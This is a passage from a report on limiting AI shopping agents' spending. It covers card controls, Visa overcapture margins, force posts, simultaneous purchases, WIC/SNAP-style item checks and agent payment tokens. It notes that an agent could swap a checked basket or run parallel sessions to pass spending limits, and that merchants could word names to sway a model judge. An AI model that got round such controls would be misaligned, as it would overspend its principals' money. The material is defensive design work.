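A company may not need its own server. Cross River's *Authorization controls* describes fixed rules that can restrict a card by merchant ID, category, country and currency, which is enough for many orders from one known shop. Lithic recommends running custom rules on Lithic's systems where possible, because any fault in the company's server affects every card payment. Bridge, whose card payments depend on blockchain transactions, warns that an extra real-time check may cause more timeouts and declines. The toner rule is worth setting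 up for an office that places many orders through agents and wants to match each charge to an order, but the single-use card is simpler for a single order.

### Whether another model should judge the charge

A second AI model could read the request and decide whether the charge fits the order. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a related design in which a cheaper model acts as an authorization controller for a shopping agent. The controller uses the product information to judge whether the product clearly resolves the shopper's main concern. If it doesn't, the agent can at most ask the shopper to confirm.

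That controller works before payment and has the product information. At authorization, a model would have only the seller, the amount and whatever the company had stored about the order. It might match `TW*HARBOR OFFICE SUPPLIES` to Harbor, but it couldn't detect that the cartridges are for the wrong printer. The agent's description of the basket wouldn't help much, because an agent that had misread the product page would repeat the mistake in its description.

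A model also has to return a decision within the deadline, and it may not return the same one every time. Merchants influence the name the model receives, so a dishonest one could try to word it to sway the decision. It's better to use a model to review the basket before the agent gets the card, and to leave the charge to plain rules. If a company does want a model at authorization, the model should be able to refuse charges that the rules allow, but not to override a refusal.

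### What each failure looks like in the logs

Stripe records a reason for each decision:

| What happened | Reason in the log | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The card's fixed limits refuse the charge | `spending_controls` | Declined |
| The server refuses Quayside | `webhook_declined` | Declined |
| The server approves the wrong cartridges | `webhook_approved` | Approved |
| The server is too slow or doesn't respond | `webhook_timeout` | Depends on the fallback |
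| Stripe can't process the server's answer | `webhook_error` | Depends on the fallback |
| The company set up neither a server nor spending rules | `card_active` | Approved |
| Stripe can't answer the card network in time | `network_fallback` | The network decides |

The entry for the wrong cartridges is the same as it would be for a correct order, so someone has to compare the order confirmation or the parcel with the original request to find the mistake.

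Charges can also go through while the company's server is broken. Stripe may record a charge as approved with the reason `webhook_error`, which means the fallback approved it without a usable answer from the company. A company that watches only for declined charges could miss the problem for weeks. It should set an alert for `webhook_error`, `webhook_timeout` and `network_fallback`, and check any charge approved under those reasons against its order.

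When Marqeta's optional fallback, *Commando Mode*, takes over after a timeout or an error, the transaction record shows `COMMANDO_AUTO` in the field for stand-in approvals. If the card network approved the charge because it couldn't reach Marqeta, that field shows `NETWORK`.

`webhook_declined` doesn't show which of the company's own checks failed. The toner server can include the failed check in the notes in its reply, for example `failed_check: merchant` for the Quayside order. The manager can then add Quayside as a supplier instead of raising a spending limit that didn't cause the decline.

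## Why a final charge can exceed the card's limit

The card settings and server rules described so far all apply to the authorization. The merchant collects its money through the clearing message, which can state a higher amount. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending controls, real-time decisions and the card's status don't apply when a merchant captures an approved charge. Cross River also doesn't apply its category, merchant, country or currency rules to clearing messages.

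Visa normally requires the two amounts to match, but its exceptions cover most of what an agent buys online.

### How much a merchant may add

An overcapture is a final charge that exceeds the authorized amount but is permitted by network rules. The merchant doesn't request approval for the extra money, so neither the card's limits nor the company's server can block it. According to *Overcapture a payment*, a guide for merchants from the processor Checkout.com, the higher amount appears on the cardholder's statement as a single transaction.

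The *Visa Core Rules and Visa Product and Service Rules* (Visa, 2024) limit how much a final charge can differ from the approved amount. The last two columns apply these limits to a $150 approval and to a user who wants to pay no more than $150.

| Purchase | Most the merchant may add | A $150 approval can clear at | Highest approval that keeps the final charge within $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online order at an ordinary shop | 15% | $172.50 | $130.43 |
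| Restaurant, bar, taxi, hairdresser or spa | 20% | $180.00 | $125.00 |
| Hotel or cruise | 15% | $172.50 | $130.43 |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $225.00 | $75.00 |

Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* lists the same percentages and says Airwallex must honor these charges. Visa revises its rules about twice a year, and these figures come from the April 2024 edition, so a company that depends on them should ask its provider whether they have changed.

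If Harbor gets approval for the $138 toner order, it can collect up to $158.70. At that maximum, the office pays $8.71 more than its $149.99 cap, even though the issuer applied the cap correctly. For a $300 car rental, 15 percent is $45, so the $75 allowance applies and the final charge can reach $375. Fifteen percent exceeds $75 only when the rental is above $500.

The 15 percent margin for online orders exists because a shop may not know the tax or shipping cost when it requests approval. Visa's *Processing Split-Shipment Card-Absent Transactions* (2020) gives the example of a $100 approval for an order that ends up costing $110. The shop ships it in two parts and collects $70 and $40 without requesting another approval. If the order costs $120, the shop should collect $100 and request a new approval for the other $20, which a single-use card would decline.

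A single-use card can pay for two shipments if the shop uses one approval for both. Visa lets online shops do this if they warn the customer beforehand, except on commercial cards enrolled in a service called Authorization and Settlement Match.

Only some shops can overcapture. Stripe offers the feature to merchants on one of its pricing plans and asks others to apply. Checkout.com's merchants also have to request it. There appears to be no public figure for how often shops use it.

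Tips can increase the final amount too. Visa doesn't let merchants include an expected tip in an estimated approval, so a restaurant that adds a tip later needs the 20 percent margin to collect it. Stripe lets American restaurants, bars and taxis collect tips by overcapture, which means charging more than the approved amount. An office lunch order approved for $150 could therefore cost $180.

### Where the final charge must match the approval

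Visa doesn't allow the final charge to exceed the authorized amount on transactions within the European Economic Area (EEA). PayPal's *MAX_CAPTURE_AMOUNT_EXCEEDED*, which explains an error message for merchants, attributes the ban to local rules in countries under PSD2, the European Union's payment services law. Elsewhere, PayPal lets merchants collect up to 115 percent of the order amount by default, and they can apply to collect more.

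Elavon's *Card brand changes February 2021* (2021) told online merchants in the EEA that they could request approval for a higher amount at the start if they expected the final total to differ. This makes a card's cap more reliable, because the issuer checks the higher amount against it. It can also cause a false decline. If a shop requests $155 for toner that would end up costing $138, a $149.99 cap blocks the order.

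The rule in Britain is less clear. In 2021 Elavon said that merchants there could still collect up to 15 percent extra while talks with the financial regulator continued. Visa's April 2024 exception names only the EEA, which doesn't include Britain. A British office can ask its card provider which rule applies now.

Visa also requires the amounts to match in some other cases:

- **Partial approvals.** If the issuer approves only part of the requested amount, the merchant can't collect more than that part.
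- **Certain supplier payments.** The amounts must match when a company pays a supplier through Visa's commercial payables service with a Visa Purchasing card. A company that needs an exact limit could ask its bank about this arrangement.
- **Most subscription renewals.** The 15 percent margin for ordinary online shops covers only payments the cardholder initiates, and Visa treats recurring charges as merchant-initiated. The $50 software renewal should therefore clear at $50. The seller can still raise the price, but it has to request approval for the new amount, and the $55 monthly cap then applies.

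These are Visa's rules, and other networks have their own. American Express allows up to 15 percent extra on online grocery and retail orders in Hong Kong. Mercury's agent cards run on Mastercard, so customers should ask Mercury for Mastercard's margins before they choose a cap.

### Requests for more money after the first approval

A merchant that doesn't know the final price can request an estimated authorization and increase it later. Visa's *Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Merchants* (2023) sets no limit on the number or size of these increases while the original approval remains valid. The merchant must tell the customer that the first amount is an estimate and more requests may follow. When an agent places the order, that notice may appear on a checkout page that no person reads, so the agent should save it with the order.

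The issuer can refuse a request to increase an approved amount, which it can't do with an overcapture, but a $149.99 per-charge cap may not block the increase. If a hotel gets approval for $140 and then twice asks for another $140, an issuer that tests only the added amount would approve all three requests, for a total of $420. A cap on the card's total spending should stop the second request. Before using a per-charge cap for travel, the customer should ask whether the issuer tests the increase alone or the new total.

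Hotels and car rental companies can also charge the card after the customer has left. Visa's rules distinguish these cases:

| Later charge | Deadline | Does the customer have to agree to it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected bill, such as extra rental fees | 24 hours after checkout or return | No |
| Tolls, parking tickets and similar costs | 90 days after checkout or return | No, but the merchant must send a receipt and an explanation |
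| Loss, theft or damage | 90 days after checkout or return | Yes, in writing and after seeing the cost (Europe has a different procedure) |

In Europe, the customer has 10 business days to send a competing repair estimate, and the merchant must wait 20 business days before charging for the damage. If they haven't agreed on the cost by then, the customer can dispute the charge.

Visa's 2023 guide sets a separate one-day approval period for delayed charges, which implies that the merchant needs a new authorization. The charge can then fail if the card is closed or has reached its total cap, though the office may still owe the money. An agent that handles the office's email could also agree to a damage claim in writing, so a person should handle those messages.

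A $700 total cap covers a 15 percent overcapture on both payments for the $600 hotel room described earlier. The $150 deposit could clear at $172.50 and the $450 balance at $517.50, for a total of $690. If the hotel also gets approval for $100 of extras, the issuer has approved the full $700, and a 15 percent overcapture can bring the final charges to $805.

The final price at a fuel pump depends on how much the driver pumps, so an American pump can first send a small request to check the card. Visa treats an approval of that request as covering up to $175, or $1,000 on a Visa fleet card. A card with a $50 per-charge cap could therefore pass the check and still be charged $120 for a fill-up. The issuer can prevent this by approving only $50, if both it and the pump support partial approvals. In Europe, the pump instead requests up to €350 at the start.

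### Charges without an approval

A force post is a charge submitted for clearing without an approved authorization. There is no approved amount to compare it with, so the overcapture percentages don't limit it.

Honest merchants sometimes complete a sale before they can get an approval. Under Visa's rules, a shop that loses its connection has 24 hours to request one, and a railway or bus company has four days. A merchant selling to passengers during a journey has until 24 hours after arrival. These exceptions matter less for online orders, because an agent at a web checkout normally has a working connection to the shop.

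Closing the card doesn't prevent a force post. In an example from Stripe, a $15 purchase closes a single-use card, and a $5 force post then arrives. Network rules require Stripe to process it, so the customer pays $20 in total and may have to dispute the $5.

Merchant Cost Consulting's *Industry News* reports that in January 2026 Mastercard introduced a fee of nine cents per force post. The fee might persuade a merchant with a faulty payment system to fix it, but is unlikely to deter a dishonest merchant.

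### Purchases made at the same moment

A card can also exceed a cumulative limit even when every final charge matches its approval. Stripe warns that a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the spending total used to check the limit. If an agent makes several purchases within that time, each can pass because the total doesn't yet include the others.

Suppose the toner card has a $149.99 weekly limit and no limit on the number of payments. The agent runs five browser sessions at once, and each orders the cartridges for $138, for a total of $690. In the worst case, Stripe approves all five payments before it updates the card's total, and Harbor adds the full 15 percent to each order, so the office pays $793.50. The office may pay less, because Stripe may update the total in time to decline some of the payments, and Harbor may add nothing.

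More sessions would raise the bound, up to the money available. Limiting the card to one payment suits a single order better, but Stripe doesn't specify whether the payment count can lag in the same way. A company that needs certainty should test the count limit with simultaneous small purchases.

The simplest remedy is to let the agent make only one purchase at a time. The software that gives the agent its card details can withhold them for the next order until the previous one has gone through or failed and the spending total includes the result. That software should enforce the rule, because separate copies of an agent may have no record of one another.

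### Leaving room under the limit

The surest way to keep an overcapture within a limit is to approve less at the start. The highest safe cap is the user's limit divided by one plus the permitted margin. For a $150 limit at an ordinary online shop, where the margin is 15%, that is $150 ÷ 1.15, or about $130. However, the issuer would then refuse a legitimate $140 order that would have cleared at exactly $140. It would also refuse Harbor's $138 order.

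For toner, the higher cap is probably better. A $138 order can exceed the $149.99 limit by at most $8.71. If a false decline costs $5 in staff time, as in the earlier examples, refusing these orders saves money only when more than about 57 percent of them would clear at the full 15 percent extra. But if a grant or contract prohibits spending more than $150, the office should use the $130 cap or buy from a shop that shows the full price, including tax and shipping, before payment.

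To keep a car rental's final charge within $300, the office has to set the cap at $225, because the charge can exceed the cap by $75. Few rentals would fit under that cap, so the office may prefer to set it at $300 and accept a possible extra $75.

Another remedy is to limit the money behind the card. A separate account with $150 in it should stop the agent from placing five $138 orders, because Stripe holds $138 for the first and leaves only $12. Stripe describes a lag in its spending totals but doesn't mention one in the balance.

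Airwallex warns that an overcapture can make the account balance negative. If the account holds $150 and a $150 approval clears at $172.50, the account is overdrawn by $22.50. A force post can have the same effect. Airwallex advises customers who often buy from merchants with these margins to keep enough money in the account to avoid a negative balance, but this also gives the agent more to spend. The office should turn off automatic top-ups on the account, or the agent may be able to spend the new money as well.

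### Comparing approved and final amounts

Since a limit can't stop every excess charge, someone has to compare what the issuer approved with what the merchant collected. For the toner order, approved at $138, the comparison might look like this:

| Final charges | Likely explanation | What the office should do |
|---|---|---|
| $138 | The shop charged the approved amount | Close the order once both cartridges arrive |
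| $69 and $69 | Two shipments under one approval | Add them together before comparing |
| $146 | Shipping or tax | Check the invoice |
| $158.70 | The full 15 percent | Ask the shop to explain the difference |
| $165 | More than Visa's margin | Ask for a refund, then consider a dispute |
| $138 and $138 | A duplicate charge or a second order | Check whether there were one or two approvals |
| $138, then $20 with no approval | A force post | Ask the shop about it, then consider a dispute |

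Software can make most of these comparisons and alert a person when the difference exceeds, say, $5. It should compare amounts in the shop's currency, because a change in the exchange rate can otherwise look like an overcapture. Stripe's transaction records include both the shop's amount and the amount in the card's currency.

Stripe tries to link each refund to its original approval, but the match can be wrong or missing. If Harbor refunds the extra $20.70 on a $158.70 charge, the software might attach the refund to another order, and the toner order would still look overpaid. A person should check unmatched refunds by merchant, amount and date.

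The office also has to keep checking after the purchase. Stripe says merchants normally capture a charge within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. Visa's 2024 rules generally give online merchants 10 days. The office could review most online orders after 10 days and travel bookings after a month, then check again later for tolls and other delayed charges.

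### Disputing the excess

The office should contact the merchant first, because a refund is usually simpler than a dispute. If the merchant refuses, the card provider needs to know what kind of error occurred. *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (Visa, 2022) has separate categories for incorrect amounts, duplicate processing and charges without a valid authorization. The last of these is the natural choice for a force post.

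A charge within the permitted margin is harder to dispute based on its amount alone. If Harbor collects $158.70, the office needs evidence that it agreed to pay less, such as a checkout page showing $138 with tax and shipping included. The agent should save that page before it pays, because the shop may change or remove it. The card's $149.99 cap isn't evidence of the agreed price, since the shop never sees it.

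The deadline for disputing a charge depends on the provider. Under Stripe's 110-day limit, a customer would have until January 25, 2027, to dispute a charge that cleared on October 7, 2026. If a toll charge from a car rental clears two months after the original payment, the customer has 110 days from that later date to dispute the toll. Customers of other providers should look up the deadline before deciding how often to review charges, because a quarterly review could miss a shorter deadline.

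## Checking the items instead of the shop

Comparing the approved and final amounts can reveal an overcharge, but not that the agent bought the wrong cartridges. An item-level check tests the goods in the basket, and three American payment systems already do this in ordinary shops. The first is WIC, a federal program that provides specific foods to low-income pregnant women, new mothers and young children. The second is SNAP, formerly called food stamps, which helps low-income households buy groceries. The third is the flexible spending account, which holds untaxed pay that an employee can spend on medical costs.

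Suppose a family in Utah takes a $36 basket to a supermarket checkout. The family's WIC card has one gallon of skim milk left and $1.50 for fruit and vegetables. The table shows how much each kind of card would pay if the family used it alone.

| Item | Price | WIC | SNAP in 2025 | SNAP in Utah since January 2026 | Health account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim milk, one gallon | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 | $0 |
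| Bananas | $2 | $1.50 | $2 | $2 | $0 |
| Cola | $8 | $0 | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| Hot roast chicken | $7 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ibuprofen | $9 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $9 |
| Printer paper | $6 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $36 | $5.50 | $14 | $6 | $9 |

A category rule would give the same answer for all six items, because they come from one shop.

### WIC matches each product to a balance

A WIC card holds quantities of food, plus a cash amount for fruit and vegetables. Each state keeps an authorized product list, an electronic file of the product codes that WIC will pay for. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *WIC EBT Operating Rules* (2024) sets out what happens at the till in states that check purchases online:

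1. The customer enters a PIN, and the till retrieves the family's remaining benefits from the state's processor.
2. The cashier scans the milk. The till looks up its barcode on the state's list and finds the food's category, its sub-category and the quantity it uses up.
3. The till compares this with the balance. The family has one gallon of skim milk left, so the first gallon fits and a second would not.
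4. The till shows the customer the proposed WIC purchase, and the customer can remove items from it.
5. The till sends the matching items to the processor, which authorizes each one and calculates what the state owes the shop.

Some states instead store the balance on a chip in the card, and the till deducts the food there.

The family can pay the missing 50 cents for the bananas with another form of payment. WIC doesn't allow splitting the payment for milk, so the balance must cover the whole item. When a customer has several kinds of benefit, the till applies the most restrictive one first. If the Utah family had all three cards, WIC would pay $5.50, SNAP would pay 50 cents toward the bananas, and the health account would pay $9. The family would owe $21 for the cola, chicken and paper.

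Checking items works only if the product list is accurate. Chilcoat and Normandeau's *Why Authorized Product List (APL) is Important to Your EBT Implementation* describes a box of dry milk that makes one quart. The list measures the specific sub-category in quarts but the broader milk category in gallons. The till deducts one unit either way, so a customer who buys a quart could have a gallon deducted. The current rules require the same unit in both places.

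The check can also be imprecise, because a state may let a shop match all its fresh produce to a single code, 4469. The record then shows, for example, $1.50 of fruit or vegetables, but not which kind. The shop doesn't have to record the weight or the number of pieces either.

### SNAP leaves the sorting to the shop

Federal law defines SNAP food broadly. Mondaq's *District Court Vacates USDA Approval Of Five State SNAP Pilot Projects* summarizes the definition as food for home consumption, except alcohol, tobacco and ready-to-eat hot food. The shop marks each product in its own database as eligible or not. The till adds up the eligible products and charges that total to the card. In 2025 the total for the Utah basket was $14, including the cola.

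State restrictions made the sorting harder in 2026. According to USDA's *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*, updated on November 12, 2026, 12 states had restrictions that were still approved and past their start dates. *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States* (Sanders, 2026) puts the number at 19 or more in early December, but that probably includes states with later start dates.

The restrictions differ by state. Utah's covers soft drinks, while Florida's also covers energy drinks, candy and prepared desserts. Arkansas restricts fruit and vegetable drinks with less than 50 percent natural juice. A barcode identifies a drink but doesn't contain its juice percentage, so the shop or its data supplier has to find the percentage for each product.

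Even a familiar term like "soft drink" needs a definition. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Nebraska Bans Unhealthy Beverages from SNAP EBT*, a notice about that state's first restrictions, defined soft drinks as carbonated drinks that could contain sugar or artificial sweeteners. The term covered diet cola but not uncarbonated sweet tea. A shop in a state that restricts "sweetened beverages" might have to treat the tea differently.

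Whether an item is allowed can also depend on where it is bought. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Clarifications on Food Restriction Waivers and Retailer Compliance* (2025) says that a walk-in shop follows the rules of the state where it is located, even for online orders. A warehouse follows the rules of the state that issued the card, which it can identify from the card number. Idaho restricts soda and Oregon does not, so a family with an Idaho card could buy cola from a shop in Oregon but not from an Oregon warehouse.

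### Nebraska's changing list

Keeping such a rule current takes a lot of work. Nebraska shops stopped accepting SNAP for soft drinks and energy drinks on January 1, 2026. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Nebraska SNAP Food Restriction Demonstration Project Waiver* then approved adding candy from November 1.

On June 22, a federal court struck down the approvals for Nebraska and four other states. Mondaq reports that the judge found USDA had relied on the wrong legal authority and failed to publish the required notice. She didn't decide whether restricting soda is good policy. Ten days later, the state was still working with shops to remove the restrictions, and many needed time to update their systems, according to Nebraska DHHS's *SNAP Food Waiver Update* (2026). Until then, a till could still refuse soda that SNAP covered again.

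USDA has since approved a new version for Nebraska, which Sanders says will start on January 1, 2027. The plaintiffs have asked the court to block it, and a second lawsuit challenges the restrictions in 18 other states. A shop may therefore have to switch the same products back on again.

Some plaintiffs in the first case had diabetes and worried about losing access to products that help them manage their blood sugar. The restrictions had no exceptions for individual circumstances. An item-level check can identify a product correctly and still refuse a purchase the person needs.

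### Health accounts use a shared list

In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service determines which goods count as medical expenses. A shop that accepts cards for flexible spending accounts normally needs an inventory information approval system (IIAS), which separates eligible goods from the rest at the till, as Paya's *What is IIAS and why is it important?* explains. For the Utah basket, the till identifies the ibuprofen as eligible, so the health card can pay $9.

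SIGIS, an industry group, maintains a shared list of eligible products for these systems. FSI's *SIG-IS Eligible Product List Access* says shops must download and apply the list at least every 30 days. Paladin's *Pharmacy* describes software that checks the list's age weekly and replaces it when it is more than 24 days old. If the shop downloads a list on the day of a check, the software will replace it after 28 days. If that download fails, the software tries again a week later, when the list is 35 days old. A manager can avoid this by requesting a new list manually.

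A new law can change which products belong on the list. SIGIS's *News & Events* reports that a March 2020 law removed the prescription requirement for over-the-counter drugs and made menstrual products eligible. A year later, the IRS clarified that masks and hand sanitizer bought mainly to prevent the spread of Covid also qualified. Other products are harder to classify, and SIGIS asked the IRS for guidance on certain items in 2018. It finished another extensive review of its criteria in 2024.

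SIGIS also introduced a standard in 2024 that lets plan administrators check customers' receipts against the same list. This should reduce cases where a product is accepted at the till but rejected by an administrator, or the reverse.

The IRS lets a pharmacy accept the cards without the inventory system if at least 90 percent of its sales in the previous tax year qualified as medical expenses. A pharmacy with $1 million in sales could sell up to $100,000 of snacks, shampoo and other ineligible goods and still qualify. This exception allows some ineligible purchases on the cards to save small pharmacies the cost of a new till system.

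According to a footnote in SIGIS's *Merchants Supporting an Inventory Information Approval System (IIAS)* (2009), some larger shops would also use the pharmacy category code until their inventory systems were ready. A supermarket could use it only at the pharmacy window, which kept groceries separate from medicines, but a drugstore could use it throughout the shop, so the code couldn't separate its snacks from its medicines.

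### What happens when the check is wrong

The WIC rules determine who bears the cost of some mistakes. Shops must apply a new product list within 48 hours of its creation. If a shop uses an older list and sells a food that the state has since removed, the state may refuse to pay. If the wrong food is deducted from a customer's balance, the customer must report the error within the same benefit period, or the state won't restore the food. When either a shop or the state misses the deadline for resolving a dispute, the party that raised the dispute wins.

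USDA enforces the SNAP restrictions by sending investigators to try to buy restricted items. Existing shops have 90 days after their state's restrictions start to fix problems. A first violation brings a warning letter. After a second, USDA can remove the shop from SNAP, though the shop can request a review and apply to return.

These penalties give shops a reason to take care, but they don't show how often tills are wrong. The WIC rules set a target for processors working for shops to cause errors that need correcting in no more than two of every 10,000 transactions. There appears to be no public measure of how often SNAP tills have approved restricted goods or refused permitted ones since January 2026.

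There is also little evidence on costs. USDA acknowledges "significant technical challenges" for shops in its memo but doesn't estimate the cost of updating tills and training staff. Bread for the World, an anti-hunger advocacy group, reports in *SNAP Food Restriction Waivers Generate Confusion and Pushback* (2026) that shoppers were confused and shops objected.

A customer can get around any of the three systems with a cashier's help. The processor receives what the till recorded, so a cashier could scan milk and hand over beer. A customer can also buy permitted food and sell it afterwards. Undercover purchases can catch dishonest cashiers, but they don't show what happens to the food after it leaves the shop.

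### Four things an item-level check needs

All three programs depend on a maintained product list, a cooperating merchant, a standard message and someone liable for mistakes. An ordinary agent purchase has little of this.

| Requirement | WIC | SNAP restrictions | Health accounts | Toner on an ordinary card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product list | State list, available daily | The shop's own markings, based on state definitions | SIGIS's shared list, applied at least every 30 days | None, unless the office writes one |
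| Cooperating merchant | Signs an agreement with the state and passes tests | Must comply to stay in SNAP | Joins SIGIS and sets up its till | Only has to accept the card |
| Message to the payer | Product codes and quantities | Eligible total | Eligible total | Seller and full price |
| Liability | The shop may go unpaid for outdated items | The shop may lose access to SNAP | The shop is responsible for its own markings | Usually the office, if the seller was honest |

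The product list is the easiest part for the office to supply. WIC tills must handle up to 50,000 products for each state, but the toner order needs only a few product codes.

The merchant's part is much harder. A shop has to pass a formal test before it can accept WIC cards, and at least one version of its system needs retesting every four years. Wyoming penalizes shops that fail to match their produce codes to the state's list, according to the Wyoming Department of Health's *Mapping Fresh Produce* (2021). Shops accept this work to serve customers who have benefits to spend. Harbor Office Supplies has no similar reason to change its checkout for one office's toner orders.

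An ordinary authorization request also doesn't list the items being bought. WIC messages have a field for product codes, but even they can list only 50 different products per online transaction.

Liability is the least obvious gap. Harbor didn't agree to enforce the office's list, so the office is responsible if the agent buys an unlisted cartridge, as it is for any mistaken purchase from an honest shop.

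### An item-level check for the toner order

The office can still check the basket before it gives the agent a card. Suppose its printer takes HX-40 cartridges and a different printer takes the HX-42 (both model numbers are invented). The manager lists the product codes for the HX-40, a quantity of two and a maximum total of $149.99. Separate software then opens the basket on the shop's site and compares it with the list. If everything matches, the software creates a single-use card for the exact total.

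This table compares that check with the earlier card, which allows two office-supply codes and up to $149.99. The item-level check accepts any shop.

| Basket | Did the office want it? | Category rule | Item-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two HX-40s from Harbor, $138 | Yes | Approves | Approves |
| Two HX-42s from Harbor, $138 | No | Approves | Refuses |
| One HX-40 and a $60 gift card from Harbor, $129 | No | Approves | Refuses |
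| Two HX-40s from a shop coded as a computer supplier, $138 | Yes | Declines | Approves |
| A new HX-40 twin pack from Harbor, $130 | Yes | Approves | Refuses until someone adds its code |
| Two counterfeits listed as HX-40s by an office-supply shop, $90 | No | Approves | Approves |
| Two HX-40s from Harbor, with two already in the cupboard, $138 | No | Approves | Approves |

Checking the items catches the wrong model and the gift card, which no category code could do. It also avoids the false decline at the computer supplier. But the original instruction asked for an office-supply shop, so a manager who meant that strictly should also check the seller.

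The check catches the wrong model only if the list is right. If the manager copies HX-42 from an old invoice, the software will approve the wrong cartridges and refuse the right ones. A person, not the agent, should copy the number from the printer or from a cartridge that works in it. A rule that allowed any toner cartridge would avoid the twin-pack problem but would approve the HX-42 again.

Each product code also needs a quantity, as it has on a WIC list. The twin pack should count as two cartridges. If the manager enters it as one and the price falls to $70, the agent could buy two packs for $140 and stay within both limits, leaving the office with four cartridges. A wrong quantity could likewise use up a gallon of the WIC customer's milk allowance on a quart.

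The cupboard example depends on what the office already has in stock. A WIC card records how much food the family may still buy, but not how much it has at home. The office could reduce the allowed quantity to zero when it has enough toner, but someone would have to keep the stock record up to date. An order with the wrong delivery address would also pass unless the software checks the address too.

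At a WIC till, one system scans the goods and requests the payment, but in the office's version the agent could also change the basket after the software has checked it, unless the seller signs the contents. The exact card limit blocks most changes that raise the price, but the agent could still swap the cartridges for something cheaper or for another item at the same price. The software should therefore compare the order confirmation with the approved basket, when there may still be time to cancel.

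Whether an item-level check is worth maintaining depends on how much the office buys. With 100 wanted purchases and 10 unwanted ones, the narrow category list led to errors costing about $327. Suppose an item-level check refuses five wanted purchases, mostly because of new packaging, and allows two unwanted ones. At the earlier costs of $5 per wrong refusal and $100 per unwanted purchase, those errors cost $225. The saving is $102, or about two hours of staff time at $50 an hour. If maintaining the list takes longer than that, the office should keep the category rule and have a person look at the basket.

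As with the 90 percent rule for pharmacies, a card locked to one shop needs no product list if nearly everything the shop sells would be acceptable. A supplier that sells only cartridges for the office's printer would be ideal, since the agent couldn't buy a gift card or the wrong model there. A general toner shop sells cartridges for many printers, so the office would still need to check the model.

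## Payment credentials tied to a seller, an amount or a cart

Software can check the toner basket before the agent gets a card, but the agent can still change the basket afterwards. Some newer payment credentials narrow this gap by fixing the seller, the amount or the cart itself before payment. (A payment credential is whatever the agent gives the seller to collect the money, such as a card number or a token that stands in for one.)

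### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

A Shared Payment Token lets one seller charge a payment method without seeing the card number. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry when it creates the token. It can also add an identifier that links the token to a cart, and can revoke the token at any time.

The seller's software must accept the token and use it to request payment. Stripe checks the limits when it receives the request. Lago's *Shared payment tokens*, a guide to billing software that accepts the tokens, says Stripe rejects the payment if the token has expired or reached its limit.

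The token's maximum looks stricter than a card's cap. Stripe's developer reference page *Class* defines the maximum as the most a seller can capture, whereas a card's cap applies only to the authorization. If Stripe enforces the definition as written, Harbor can't collect $158.70 on a token with a $138 maximum.

Stripe's shared payment token doesn't restrict which goods an agent can buy. *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* lists no product field among the usage limits, and Stripe doesn't describe any check of a linked cart's contents. Stripe also treats a token as used up when it reaches its maximum, which suggests that a seller could take several smaller payments. A token for $149.99 might then pay for two $70 toner orders. An agent would prevent this by setting the maximum to the price of one order, as Stripe expects.

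Stripe's seller guide marked the tokens as a private preview in June 2026. By late November, Stripe listed them as a supported way for agents to pay, but companies still had to apply for its agent-card service.

### Link's wallet for agents

Link's approval step starts when the agent submits a request. The request must include the amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters, and it can also list the items. The customer approves it with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan.

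The type of credential depends on what the seller accepts. Stripe recommends a Shared Payment Token for sellers that accept one and a "Link pay token" for Stripe checkouts that support it. At an ordinary card form, the agent uses a one-time card, so Harbor doesn't have to change anything. In Stripe's sample, that card is valid for 12 hours from the request.

The approval screen might show two HX-40 cartridges, but the agent wrote that description, and Stripe doesn't document any check of it against the seller's basket. Link tells customers that they are giving "only an approval of the proposed spend amount" and are responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product.

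At the launch in April 2026, Hill said Stripe planned to let people choose when agents could buy without further approval. In November, Link still required approval for every purchase. It listed the service as available to customers in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore, but Stripe's October developer guide listed only the United States and Canada. Link's help page gives both 10 minutes and 30 minutes as the deadline for answering a request, so it's safer to answer within 10.

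### Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay

In Visa Intelligent Commerce, the user confirms a purchase instruction with a passkey. The agent then retrieves a credential for a specific merchant and amount and can enter it in an ordinary guest checkout. Visa says it checks that the agent's request for the credential matches the instruction, and that the merchant's authorization request matches the credential. Users can also preset dollar limits, merchant categories or approval prompts, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*.

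Visa acknowledges that it needs a way to link the merchant identifier supplied by the agent to the one supplied by the acquirer. Merchant-locked cards have the same problem. Visa's encrypted instruction can hold up to 512,000 bytes, more than enough for a cartridge's model number. But an ordinary authorization request doesn't list the goods, so Visa would have nothing to compare the model number with.

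In January 2026, Visa described the service as still in development and deployment. In April it announced a simpler connection for businesses, Intelligent Commerce Connect. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* reported that selected partners were piloting it and that wider availability was expected during 2026. By November, Visa had published instructions for live payments, but companies that run agents first had to get its approval and register their agents.

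Merchants can accept these credentials through their usual checkout. A merchant that also wants to recognize approved agents has to support Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a separate system in which the agent sends the merchant a digital signature.

Mastercard's program is called Agent Pay. Stripe says Mastercard can create an agent token from a Stripe-issued card, but it is less clear which terms Mastercard enforces. Digital Applied's *Mastercard Verifiable Intent*, a vendor's blog post, describes a related credential that records the consumer's spending mandate and lets issuers and merchants verify that it exists. The post is weak evidence of how Mastercard handles a charge that doesn't match the mandate. A company considering Agent Pay should ask where it is live, which terms it enforces, who refuses a charge that breaks them and whether the merchant must support it.

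### Signed mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes furthest toward fixing the goods. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how a purchase works when the user is present:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant digitally signs the checkout.
2. Software calculates a hash of the signed checkout, which is a short code that changes if any part of the checkout changes.
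3. The agent prepares two mandates, or authorizations, containing that hash. The Checkout Mandate is for the merchant, and the Payment Mandate is for the companies handling the payment.
4. A trusted screen, which doesn't rely on an AI model, shows the user the details and obtains approval. The mandates are then signed.
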